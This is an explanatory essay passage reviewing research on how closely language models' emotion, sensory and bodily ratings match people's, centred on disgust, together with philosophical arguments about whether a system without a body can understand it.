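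Real models make errors of this kind. Romeo and Testolin found that GPT-4o often overestimated the intensity of people's emotions, especially for pictures that provoked strong reactions. It rated one picture 6 for sadness when the human average was 1.4. In Nowicki and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1's disgust ratings on one collection correlated with people's slightly better than those of a much smaller model, Qwen-VL-2.5 7B (0.86 against 0.84). But GPT-4.1's ratings were further from the human averages, differing by 1.12 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.86 for the smaller model. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) warns of a similar problem with GPT-4o's pleasantness ratings for 13,914 words, which correlated highly with people's ratings but had a considerably different distribution.

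A correlation can also make a model look worse than it is, because even a perfect model can't perfectly match unreliable human averages. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that the highest correlation we can expect is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is about 0.89 when the reliability is 0.8.

Averages also hide disagreement. If half the guests rate their disgust at the soup as 1 and the other half as 7, a model that always answers 4 matches the average but not any guest's rating.

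Answers from the models that Ogg and colleagues tested varied less than people's answers on every scale, and Romeo and Testolin found the same. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking one model the same question 20 times is not much like asking 20 people. Researchers can also make a model's answers vary more by raising its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word.

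A more informative check is whether a model's answers vary most on the items that divide people. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) applies this check to the social impressions people form from spelling in tweets. The models did poorly at reproducing which tweets people disagreed about. Disagreement also makes the average harder to predict. In Romeo and Testolin's study, GPT-4o's errors in rating the six emotions were larger for pictures on which people's ratings varied more (r = 0.69).

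### The same groups, but not the same details

A model could use a rating scale differently from people and still group things as they do. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues tested this in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), using 550 short clips that people had rated for 80 emotions. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate the same ratings, then built one map from the human ratings and another from the model's, with clips that aroused similar emotions placed close together. They then had an algorithm line up the two maps by shape alone, without telling it which clip was which.

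If the maps were identical and every clip had a distinctive position, each clip would be matched to itself. Only 2.4% were, compared with 16.4% when the researchers aligned maps from two groups of people. Gemini did much better on broad categories. When the researchers divided the clips into ten categories based on people's reactions, 50.5% were matched to the right category, compared with 66.2% for the two groups of people and about 18% by chance.

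Gemini did well when a single frame revealed the emotion. In a second set of clips, it correctly predicted disgust at insects gathering in dirty places. It did badly when the reaction depended on what was happening. When someone on a sled narrowly missed a car, people felt relief, but Gemini predicted amusement most strongly.

### How the CoRE benchmark works

*Too Categorical to be Human* examines the variety within each emotion. People can be disgusted by a blocked sink or a colleague's remark, and may evaluate the two situations quite differently even though they call both feelings disgust. The researchers tested whether models' evaluations vary as much as people's.

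The CoRE benchmark contains 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions, with 17 scenarios for disgust. The researchers began with examples from a 1985 psychology study, used GPT-4o to write more, and had two people check each one. The 17 appraisal dimensions include how certain the reader was about what was happening and who was responsible. Each scenario names its emotion, so differences between the ratings of disgust scenarios can't come from readers mistaking some of them for anger scenarios.

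The researchers gave 72 American participants 30 scenarios each, and each person was asked for 510 ratings in about an hour. Excluding anyone who failed an attention check or skipped too much left 41 participants and an average of 3.7 ratings per scenario on each dimension. Eight models rated all 270 scenarios. They included older and newer systems from OpenAI and Google, as well as models with public weights such as DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B.

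### Measuring variety within an emotion

Each scenario's 17 ratings place it as a point in a 17-dimensional space, so the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. The between-emotion distance is how far apart two emotions' clouds are. To find the within-emotion distance, the researchers randomly split one emotion's cloud into halves, measured how far apart the halves were, and averaged the result over 30 splits. If a model gives every disgust scenario the same ratings, the halves coincide and this distance is zero. The researchers' "separation ratio" is the average between-emotion distance divided by the average within-emotion distance.

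Both measures use the 2-Wasserstein distance. For two clouds with the same number of points, the calculation pairs each point in one cloud with a point in the other so that the average squared gap is as small as possible. The distance is the square root of that average. In one dimension, the best pairing matches the ratings in order, from lowest to highest.

Here is an invented example with four disgust scenes, four guilt scenes and one question about how responsible the person felt for what happened.

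| | Disgust scenes | Guilt scenes | Between | Within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.75 |
| Model | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 5 | 0.33 | 15 |

For people, the pairs are 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 7 and 9. Every gap is 2, so the between-emotion distance is 2. The disgust scenes can be split into halves in three ways. Putting 1 and 3 against 5 and 7 gives a distance of 4. The other two splits, 1 and 5 against 3 and 7, and 1 and 7 against 3 and 5, each give 2, so the average is 2.67. The guilt scenes have the same average, so the ratio is 2 divided by 2.67, or 0.75.

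In the model's responsibility ratings, every gap between disgust and guilt is 5. Of the three ways to split the ratings within an emotion, one puts both 2s against both 3s, a distance of 1, and the other two produce identical halves. The average distance is 0.33, so the gap between the emotions is 15 times as large. The model agrees with people that guilt involves more responsibility than disgust, but its ratings don't reflect cases where people are disgusted by a mess they made themselves. People's ratings for the two emotions overlap, so a 5 could belong to either, but the model's ratings don't overlap.

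### Tighter clouds, further apart

The real differences are much smaller than those in the invented example, but they are in the same direction for all eight models. The last row of the table gives the results after the researchers added random noise to the models' ratings to imitate the unreliability of the human averages.

| | Between | Within | Ratio | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
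| Models | 5.31–5.44 | 2.15–2.80 | 1.90–2.53 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Models with added noise | 5.17–5.31 | 2.96–3.43 | 1.51–1.80 | 0.52–0.69 |

Without added noise, the models' emotions were 14% to 17% further apart than people's, and the variety within each emotion was 22% to 40% lower, so the lower variety accounts for most of the difference in the ratio. The two measures aren't independent, because the researchers rescaled each dimension to have the same total variation, which means that less variation within emotions leaves more between them. The newest models had some of the highest ratios, led by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 2.53, so general progress in AI has not removed this difference.

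The last column shows how well a simple classifier could identify the emotion from a scenario's 17 ratings alone. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 15 emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and guessing would give about 0.07. The classifier scored only 0.26 when it used people's ratings, but at least 0.63 with every model's.

Disgust was among the hardest emotions to recover from people's ratings. The classifier mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt when it used people's ratings, but only 17% when it used models' ratings. In a separate test, a different type of classifier that chose only between disgust and contempt had an accuracy of 0.46 on people's ratings, slightly below chance. This pair also showed the largest gap between people and a model, at 0.50.

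People probably do experience disgust and contempt differently, but the questionnaire may not capture the difference because none of its 17 questions mentions contamination or nausea. The models' ratings on the same questions still differed enough for the classifier to separate the two emotions, possibly because models rely more heavily on responsibility than people do. Pairs of emotions that differ in who is responsible (oneself, another person or circumstances) were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart as other pairs for the models. For people, they were 1.06 times as far apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

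The models' ratings also matched their own explanations better than people's did. The researchers asked people and models which dimensions distinguish one emotion from another, then compared the answers with the dimensions that separated the two emotions in their ratings. The rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.55 for the models and 0.06 for people. A model may apply much the same general description of each emotion in both tasks, while people may react to each situation as it comes, with little insight into how they do it.

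### Could noisy human ratings explain the gap?

Even a perfect model would correlate at no more than about 0.66 with human averages whose reliability is only 0.44, because the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. Noise is an even bigger problem for a study of variety, because one careless or unusual rater can move a disgust scenario away from the others and make people's responses look more varied than they are.

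The researchers first estimated how the human ratio would change with more raters. They recalculated it using only one rater per scenario, then up to two, and so on. It was 1.09 with one rater and rose to 1.29 with all of them. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of raters gave 1.39, still well below 1.90, the lowest ratio for any model. This estimate assumes the trend continues far beyond the four or so raters they had.

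They also made the models' ratings as noisy as people's by adding random noise for each scenario and question. The noise had a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the human average, which is the standard deviation of the human ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. If four people's ratings had a standard deviation of 3, for example, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.5. They repeated the procedure five times.

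The models' ratios fell to between 1.51 and 1.80. In all five repetitions, every model still placed emotions significantly further apart than people did. Seven of the models also still showed significantly less variety within emotions than people did, but QwQ 32B did so in only three of the five repetitions.

The direction of the result therefore stays the same, but its size depends heavily on the correction. After the researchers added noise, only about a third to a half of each model's original gap in the ratio remained. A ratio is very sensitive to extra spread when its denominator is small, which helps explain why adding noise had a much larger effect than adding imaginary raters. The classifier result is more robust, since 65% to 80% of each model's gap in macro-F1 remained.

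Better data might still change these findings, because the study can't show how much any one person's disgust varies. Each participant saw 30 scenarios spread over 15 emotions, and only about two of them involved disgust. Different people rated different scenarios, so some of the variety in the human ratings comes from differences between people rather than between situations. To separate the two, researchers would need each person to rate many disgusting situations.

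### Models agree with one another

The researchers next tested whether different models have similar clouds for the same emotion. For comparison, they randomly divided the participants into eight groups, to match the eight models, and repeated this 300 times. The average distance was 2.37 between two models and 4.14 between two groups of people. Models from the same company were not detectably closer to each other than to other companies' models, which suggests that shared training data matters more than each company's methods.

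The researchers ranked the 17 dimensions by average rating for each emotion and compared only the rankings. For disgust, agreement was 0.85 among the models and 0.38 among the groups of people, where 1 means identical rankings. This was the largest gap for any of the 15 emotions.

This comparison puts people at a disadvantage. Each group had about five members, and fewer than four ratings per scenario were shared among eight groups, so most of a group's scores each came from a single person. Adding noise to the models increased the distance between them to 3.76, while shrinking their clouds to the size of the human ones instead increased it to 2.77. The paper doesn't report the effect of both corrections together. For disgust, the noise alone brought the distance between models to 4.39, close to the 4.59 between groups of people and within the range that the random divisions produced. The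 evidence that models agree unusually closely about disgust is therefore weaker than the evidence that they separate emotions too sharply.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) similarly found that models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 on average but with people's at only 0.47. If three chatbots agree on whether a guest will be disgusted, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

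### Labels, personas and training

Naming the emotion might have encouraged the models to give stereotyped answers. When the researchers left the name out, the models' ratios fell to between 1.47 and 2.01. The ratio for people, who had seen the emotion named, was 1.31.

When the emotion was not named, the models often took a scenario to be about a different one. Another AI system read their descriptions of how they would feel and matched them to the intended emotion only 53% of the time on average. The models recognised at least three quarters of the disgust scenarios, making disgust one of the easier emotions, but they never recognised contempt. A gap with people remained even among the scenarios that a model had understood as intended.

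Giving the models personas didn't make their ratings vary as people's do, either. Telling them they were from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan made no statistically detectable difference to their ratings. Asking about another person's evaluation instead of the model's own separated the emotions even more sharply.

Personality had more effect. The researchers described the persona as high or low on each of five traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. This made every model's answers more varied, reducing the separation ratio, but in 81% of the combinations of model and personality, the ratings moved further from people's, most of all for disagreeable personas. The personas affected disgust less than any other emotion. A persona low in openness changed 47% of the comparisons between an emotion and a dimension, while one high in openness changed only 4%, so the models'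 ordinary answers may already resemble those of an open-minded person.

Many researchers think chatbots give similar answers because post-training rewards a narrow range of approved replies. The Penn State team tested this explanation on six versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small model whose developers have published copies from several stages of its training. Because a model fresh from pretraining may not reply with a number when instructed to, the researchers calculated the probability that each version assigned to every point on the scale and took the most probable point as its rating.

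After pretraining, the model already showed less variety within each emotion than people did. Its separation between emotions was also weaker than people's at first, and changed most after midtraining, when the developers used material rich in reasoning. Post-training made the model more certain of each rating but barely changed the variety within emotions or the separation between them.

Training this model to be a good assistant therefore didn't cause the lack of variety. The researchers suspect the training text instead, because different writers' descriptions of an emotion tend to converge on its typical causes. The test covers only one small model, and post-training may matter more in others. Still, the explanation is plausible for disgust, since writers who want a reader to recognise it will usually choose rotten meat over a licked lollipop.

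## Can a system without a body or a life understand disgust?

Gemini 3 Flash has never smelled or tasted anything, but its disgust ratings for one set of pictures match the average person's almost as well as two groups of people match each other. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a system like this understands disgust or merely uses the word correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

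The best-known arguments against machine understanding may not all use "understand" in the same sense. They concern how words connect to things, how words connect to speakers' intentions, and what it is like to have an experience. A good reply to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks how symbols could mean anything to the system that processes them. He gives the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who would find each character defined only by more characters. People can interpret a computer's output, as they can interpret a book, but Harnad considers such meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads.

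Learning Chinese as a *second* language from the same dictionary would be difficult but perhaps possible. Cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts, but Harnad points out that they can draw on a first language and their experience of the world.

Harnad believed that a machine could link words to what they refer to, and not only to other words, if its basic symbols were connected to sensory input. It would need internal copies of what its senses pick up, so that it could compare one horse with another. It would also need to learn to detect the features that distinguish horses from donkeys. The names of such categories would be its basic symbols, and it could combine them to learn new words by definition. For instance, a system that could already recognise pots and urine could learn what a bedpan is without seeing one. For core disgust, the basic symbols would presumably have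 to include something like nausea or the smell of rot.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped neural networks would be part of the solution. His argument therefore doesn't apply directly to language models, which are neural networks. But Harnad wanted the networks to learn from the senses, and a network that learns only from text can still relate words only to other words. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends the argument to such systems, holding that a system doesn't represent meanings if its representations are connected to one another by statistical associations but not to anything in the world.

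### The octopus test

In a related argument, Bender and Koller (2020) claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because it receives words without the speaker's intentions. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, and understanding as working out what the speaker meant. The soup guest, for example, says "I had a late lunch" to turn down the soup without insulting the host.

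In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and replies in one islander's place. It manages small talk well. When the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages have received similar replies. But it couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. When a bear attacks the islander, who begs for help making a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

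Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible answers to such questions. They were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, including plenty about bears, and most were also trained on pictures, so they differ somewhat from the systems Bender and Koller imagined. Even so, useful advice has turned out to require much less contact with the world than the thought experiment suggests.

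Another part of the argument has held up better. Bender and Koller point out that the islander is the one making sense of the octopus's replies, because people assume that anyone who writes English means something by it. Someone who tells a chatbot about the soup and reads "How revolting!" will naturally take this as an expression of disgust, whatever process produced it.

### Mary's room

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see a ripe tomato and why they then say "red". When she leaves the room and sees colours, she seems to learn something new. Jackson concludes that some facts are not physical.

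Jackson was arguing against physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, rather than making a point about machines. But he adds that the same argument applies to taste and bodily sensations, so Mary could be an expert on disgust who has never felt sick.

This version of Mary would know that the guest will refuse the soup, what excuse the guest will give, and how the guest's stomach will react. Whatever she learns when she first feels sick can't improve these predictions, because they were already perfect. If Jackson is right, a system could predict disgust without error and still not know what disgust feels like.

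Jackson's second example is closer to a language model's position. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees a single red, and he sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time. Researchers who studied his eyes could find out which wavelengths he separates, and so predict which pile he would put each new tomato in. They still wouldn't know what the extra colour looks like. Similarly, a model trained on people's descriptions could learn to sort disgusting dishes from acceptable ones without knowing the feeling that people sort them by.

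Many philosophers reject Jackson's conclusion. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* describes and, as its title suggests, opposes David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow's proposal that Mary gains new abilities rather than a new fact. For example, she can now recognise red by sight and imagine it. Jackson eventually gave up the argument too, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he holds that one could in principle deduce what red looks like from enough information about the physical nature of our world.

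Neither reply gives much support to the idea that a language model can understand disgust. If Mary gained only abilities, a system that has never felt nausea still lacks the ability to recognise it from the inside. Jackson's later view would help only a system with an extremely full account of the physical world, and a model has only what people happened to record.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

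Piantadosi and Hill (2022) respond most directly to the octopus thought experiment in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point at, and a "perpetual motion machine" can't exist, yet both expressions mean something.

Even the meaning of a word for an ordinary object may depend less on the object's physical properties than it seems to. Piantadosi and Hill observe that a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, exist only online or, in a society of intelligent ants, consist of a scent. These stamps have almost nothing physical in common, but they all count as stamps because somebody pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it will be delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, the meaning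 of "stamp" consists largely of its connections to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery, so a model that has learned those connections has learned much of the meaning.

Disgust fits this theory quite well. A fried cockroach, a licked lollipop, a disliked person's laundered shirt and soup in a new bedpan belong together because people treat them all as contaminated, even though they don't look, smell or taste alike. Contamination is connected to touching, eating, washing and keeping away. The soup may smell delicious, so smelling it wouldn't help anyone understand what is wrong with it.

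Piantadosi and Hill also explain that text might contain these connections because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. A learner can work backwards from the writing to the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They cite research in which a model trained on text learned much about which colours are close to which others. But they insist that nobody can tell from a model's training data or design which concepts it has, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The studies of emotion vectors have begun to do this.

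Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models' concepts are the same as people's. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they regard this as one missing part of the concept, like not knowing that water is H₂O. People had a meaningful concept of water long before they knew any chemistry. Piantadosi and Hill accept that perception and agency like ours may lead to the richest understanding.

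Whether a system without a body can understand disgust then depends largely on whether nausea is just one part of the concept among many, as appearance is for coconuts, or the part that explains the rest. In moral disgust, nausea seems to be one part among many, since people can condemn a cruel remark as disgusting without feeling sick. The case that nausea is central is stronger for core disgust, because a learner who knew only that people avoid certain foods and wash after touching them might confuse disgust with fear of poisoning.

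Conceptual roles don't answer Jackson's argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* notes that Mary's knowledge already includes functional roles (the causes and effects of each mental state). She knows how red connects to everything else, yet she still seems to learn something when she sees it.

Some philosophers accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with what they refer to. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* credits Mandelkern and Linzen with the suggestion that language models, which learn from that community's texts, may inherit reference in a similar way. If so, the word "nausea" in a model's output refers to nausea. But the model may still know little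 about nausea, just as someone who has only heard the name Andromeda may know little about galaxies.

### What people blind from birth know about sight

People blind from birth are in some ways real-life counterparts of Mary, and they know a lot about seeing. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes research by Landau and Gleitman in which blind children used "look", "see" and colour words appropriately. It also describes a study by Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults gave virtually indistinguishable judgements of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning.

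Brain scans show a similar pattern. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* examined a region of the left temporal lobe that responds more to verbs than to nouns. Its activity distinguished between verbs about light, sound, the hands and the mouth, and did so about equally well in blind and sighted people.

Other studies have found differences. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* lists several that involve colour terms or concepts such as transparency and perspective. It also suggests that metaphors may need less sensory knowledge than literal descriptions. For example, a person needs to have seen how camera shake differs from the murkiness of a dirty lens to describe a photograph accurately as "moved". But they may understand that a report gives "a moved photo" of a situation just by knowing that such a photo is a distorted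 record.

The same may be true of disgust. A system without a nose could work out what people mean when they say a contract stinks, because the metaphor uses only a few of the word's associations. It is harder to learn from descriptions how to tell spoiled milk from cheese that is supposed to smell that way.

Blind people's knowledge is strong evidence that language can make up for a missing sense, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a system with no senses at all.

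Blind people can learn many "visual" facts through other senses. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls concepts such as shape and size "remappable", because people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them by touch. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* concludes from earlier research that blind children mention what they hear and touch more often than sighted children do. Colour is a fairer comparison with a system that has no body, since nobody can feel whether a tomato is red. But even when blind people learn about colour from language, they understand the rest of that language partly through their bodies. A blind child who knows what hearing a distant dog is like has a good starting point for working out what seeing one is like. In Harnad's terms, the child is more like the cryptologist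 than like someone learning a first language from a dictionary.

Blind children also learn words in the company of people who answer them, correct them and care what happens to them. A child who reaches for something rotten may hear "Don't touch that, it's filthy!" while somebody pulls the child's hand away. The child gets the tone of voice, the pull and perhaps a smell along with the words, while a language model in pretraining gets only the sentence.

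When it comes to disgust, the human most like a language model would be someone who had never felt sick or revolted but had otherwise led an ordinary life. Even this person would have an advantage over the model, because they would have eaten meals, smelled drains and watched other people grimace.

Much of what sighted people know is also second-hand. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities* points out that people can understand the word "dragon" without having seen one. Experiments can help show which parts of a word's meaning can be learned second-hand.

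### Feelings, senses and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two large earlier surveys. The words were rated on 18 dimensions. Seven of these, including valence, arousal and how easy something is to imagine, didn't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six were sensory, including smell, taste and interoception, and five asked how much people experience what the word refers to through actions of a body part, such as the hands or the mouth and throat.

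When asked the original sensory and motor questions, the models replied that they had no biological body and couldn't experience anything through one. The researchers therefore changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience", so the test became whether the models could predict people's experience.

The models matched people best on the non-sensory dimensions, less well on the sensory ones and least well on the motor ones. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of this in 16 of the 28 non-sensory combinations of model and dimension, 4 of the 24 sensory ones and 2 of the 20 motor ones.

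These categories don't directly show how the models would do on disgust, because disgust belongs to all three. Its unpleasantness is a matter of valence, which the researchers counted as non-sensory because the question doesn't name a sense, though they acknowledge that it may still depend on the body. Smell, taste and nausea count as sensory, while spitting and gagging involve the mouth and throat. The table gives the results for these dimensions. Each number is the gap between how well people agree with one another and how well the model agrees with them, in units of the typical spread. Zero means the model agrees with a person as well as another person would, and a negative number means it agrees better.

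| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Interoception | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Mouth and throat | 1.82 | 0.27 | 1.68 | 2.53 |

All four models did well on valence. On the other dimensions most relevant to disgust, three of them did badly, but GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as much as two people agree with each other. GPT-4 has no tongue or stomach, so at least these ratings don't seem to require either. It may have memorized some of the published ratings, but that wouldn't explain why it did worse on other dimensions from the same survey, such as sound.

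The researchers suspect that training on images helped. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions closely related to vision, and how closely a dimension related to vision accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement. For PaLM and Gemini, the figure was 26%. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

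These are old models. The researchers collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023, and they tested Gemini 1.0. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Further training can also remove much of the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of words. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar. For English words, the correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words, so the model had done more than memorise the ratings.

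However, the improvement depended heavily on the form of the training. When the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini with questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings were no better than the original model's on 5 of the 11 dimensions, including smell, interoception and the mouth. Training on ratings may therefore have partly taught the model how to fill in a particular questionnaire. The model also improved without having a body, so a high score on such a questionnaire can't be evidence that a system has bodily experience.

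### What comes to mind without prompting

A rating task names the property to consider, so a model asked how strongly "funeral" relates to emotion doesn't have to identify emotion as relevant itself. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models with and without this kind of cue.

In the test without help, the researchers asked each model for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, and repeated this ten times. Another AI model then sorted the answers into four categories: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and verbal association. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Verbal associations are tied more closely to language, such as related abstract words.

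The researchers calculated how often each category came up for each noun, then correlated the models' figures with people's. A model's score wouldn't fall if it mentioned feelings half as often as people do for every noun, but it would if the model connected feelings with the wrong nouns. Suppose feelings make up 80% of people's answers for "shame", 50% for "adventure" and 10% for "theory". A model whose figures for those nouns were 30%, 10% and 20% would have a correlation of only 0.43 with people.

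Llama 3.1 70B had the highest correlation of any model, about 0.37 averaged over the four categories. The estimated ceiling, based on how consistently people answer, was 0.97. Larger and newer models did no better, with GPT-5.4 at 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.26. The models shown in detail also gave far more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and internal states. As in the CoRE study, models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

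In the test with help, the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality, colour and taste or smell. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The paper gives the ceiling as about 0.89 in its main text but 0.78 in an appendix, though the two figures may measure different things. If 0.78 is the correlation between two panels of people, a perfect model could reach its square root, about 0.88. The best model would then have some room to improve, but it would already predict one panel's ratings about as well as a second panel would.

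| | Best model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Free association, 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Free association, 236 other abstract words | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Direct ratings, 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

The ratings also show that the sensory gap has narrowed since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 on the sensory dimensions, and in several model families larger versions did far better than smaller ones. For Gemma 3, the correlation rose from −0.09 in the smallest version to 0.70 in the largest. Nearly all the models did well on the emotional and social dimensions, and their results there varied much less with size. Movement remained a weakness, with a correlation of only 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these figures rest on a single question about how much a word relates to moving oneself.

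The free-association scores may exaggerate the difference between models and people. The original participants answered in German, while the models received English translations of the nouns, and different coders sorted the two sets of answers. When Chlapanis and colleagues had people re-sort some of the models' answers, the scores hardly changed, but those people had not sorted the original German answers. The ceiling of 0.97 reflects only differences among the original participants, so a new group of people tested in English might not reach it.

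Neither problem explains the large gap in the second free-association experiment. That experiment needed no translation, and its AI coder agreed with the original human coding more often than two human coders had agreed with each other. It also included concrete words, on which the best model reached 0.53 against a ceiling of at least 0.92. A shortfall this large for ordinary objects suggests that models approach the whole task differently from people, although the researchers regard the gap as specific to abstract concepts. Models may treat a request for properties as a request for a definition, which is often what a chatbot's users want.

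The models contained the relevant information despite their low scores. The researchers broke down the activations of two versions of Gemma 3 into simpler patterns and found some that tracked people's ratings of most dimensions, often with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. Strengthening the pattern for internal states in the smaller version made it give more answers about feelings. But when nobody asked about feelings, the model used this information less than people do.

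This difference matters for disgust because people normally feel disgust without being prompted. The guest served soup in a new bedpan doesn't need to be asked whether the bedpan is relevant. A model asked whether guests would mind eating from a new bedpan will very likely say that they would. But a model with the same knowledge might still suggest new bedpans if asked only for cheap, sterile containers that hold two litres of hot liquid. Free association is only a rough guide to this risk, because saying what comes to mind is a different task from planning a meal.

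### Where people feel it

None of these tests covered what happens in a person's body during a particular experience. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) studied this with 347 photographs in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*. In an earlier study, 511 people rated how beautiful some of the photographs were, chose the emotions they felt most strongly and marked where in the body they felt something. The researchers put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

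The models' beauty ratings were linked to roughly the same emotions as people's. Both people and models rated a photograph as less beautiful the more disgust it aroused. The models' beauty ratings also correlated with people's, although they were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale.

The models' reports of bodily sensations differed from people's. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for more beautiful photographs, and no other part of the body showed a significant relationship. Most of the models showed no such link with the upper abdomen and reported weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful photographs. For arousal, people's reports showed a link only with the lower abdomen, while the models often reported stronger sensations across the whole body.

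Abe and colleagues suggest that language is a poor source of knowledge about interoception. Two people can look at the same tomato and agree to call it red, but neither can feel what is happening in the other's stomach. People also vary in how well they notice their internal sensations and put them into words. If their descriptions don't consistently match what is happening inside them, even an enormous amount of text may not show how the two are related.

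The differences between people's and models' answers could also have more mundane explanations. People clicked on a picture of a body, while the models gave a number for each of seven named parts, so the two sets of answers aren't strictly comparable. Some developers have also trained models not to imply that they have bodies. The researchers quote principles that Anthropic has used to train Claude, including one that favours the response least likely to imply that the model has a body. A model trained this way might know where people feel beauty and still give odd answers about sensations. Xu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by asking about people in general.

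The study provides little evidence about the bodily side of disgust, because it related sensations only to beauty, valence and arousal. Models may well do better on disgust than on beauty, because English has many stock phrases that place disgust in the stomach and throat, and few that place beauty in the upper abdomen. GPT-4's good interoception ratings are consistent with this, since they concern knowledge that people often put into words. Researchers could test this by asking models where in the body people feel disgust when they look at a range of photographs, and comparing the answers with people's own body maps.

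### Which kinds of understanding the evidence supports

To say that a system "understands disgust" could mean at least five things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| What the system can do | In the case of the soup | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise disgusting things | Notice in a photograph that the pot is a bedpan | Good for models that take images, mainly for visible causes such as dirt |
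| Connect disgust with other concepts | Explain that the bedpan suggests contamination although it is clean | Good when a question names the dimension, as in the ratings collected by Chlapanis and colleagues |
| Use the concept without prompting | Think of the guests' reaction while choosing containers | Weak, judging by free association |
| Know what disgust does to the body | Say where a guest would feel it, and how strongly | Mixed: Xu and colleagues found good interoception ratings from GPT-4, but Abe and colleagues found poor matches for beauty |
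| Know how disgust feels | Know what the guest's queasiness is like | None of these experiments tests this |

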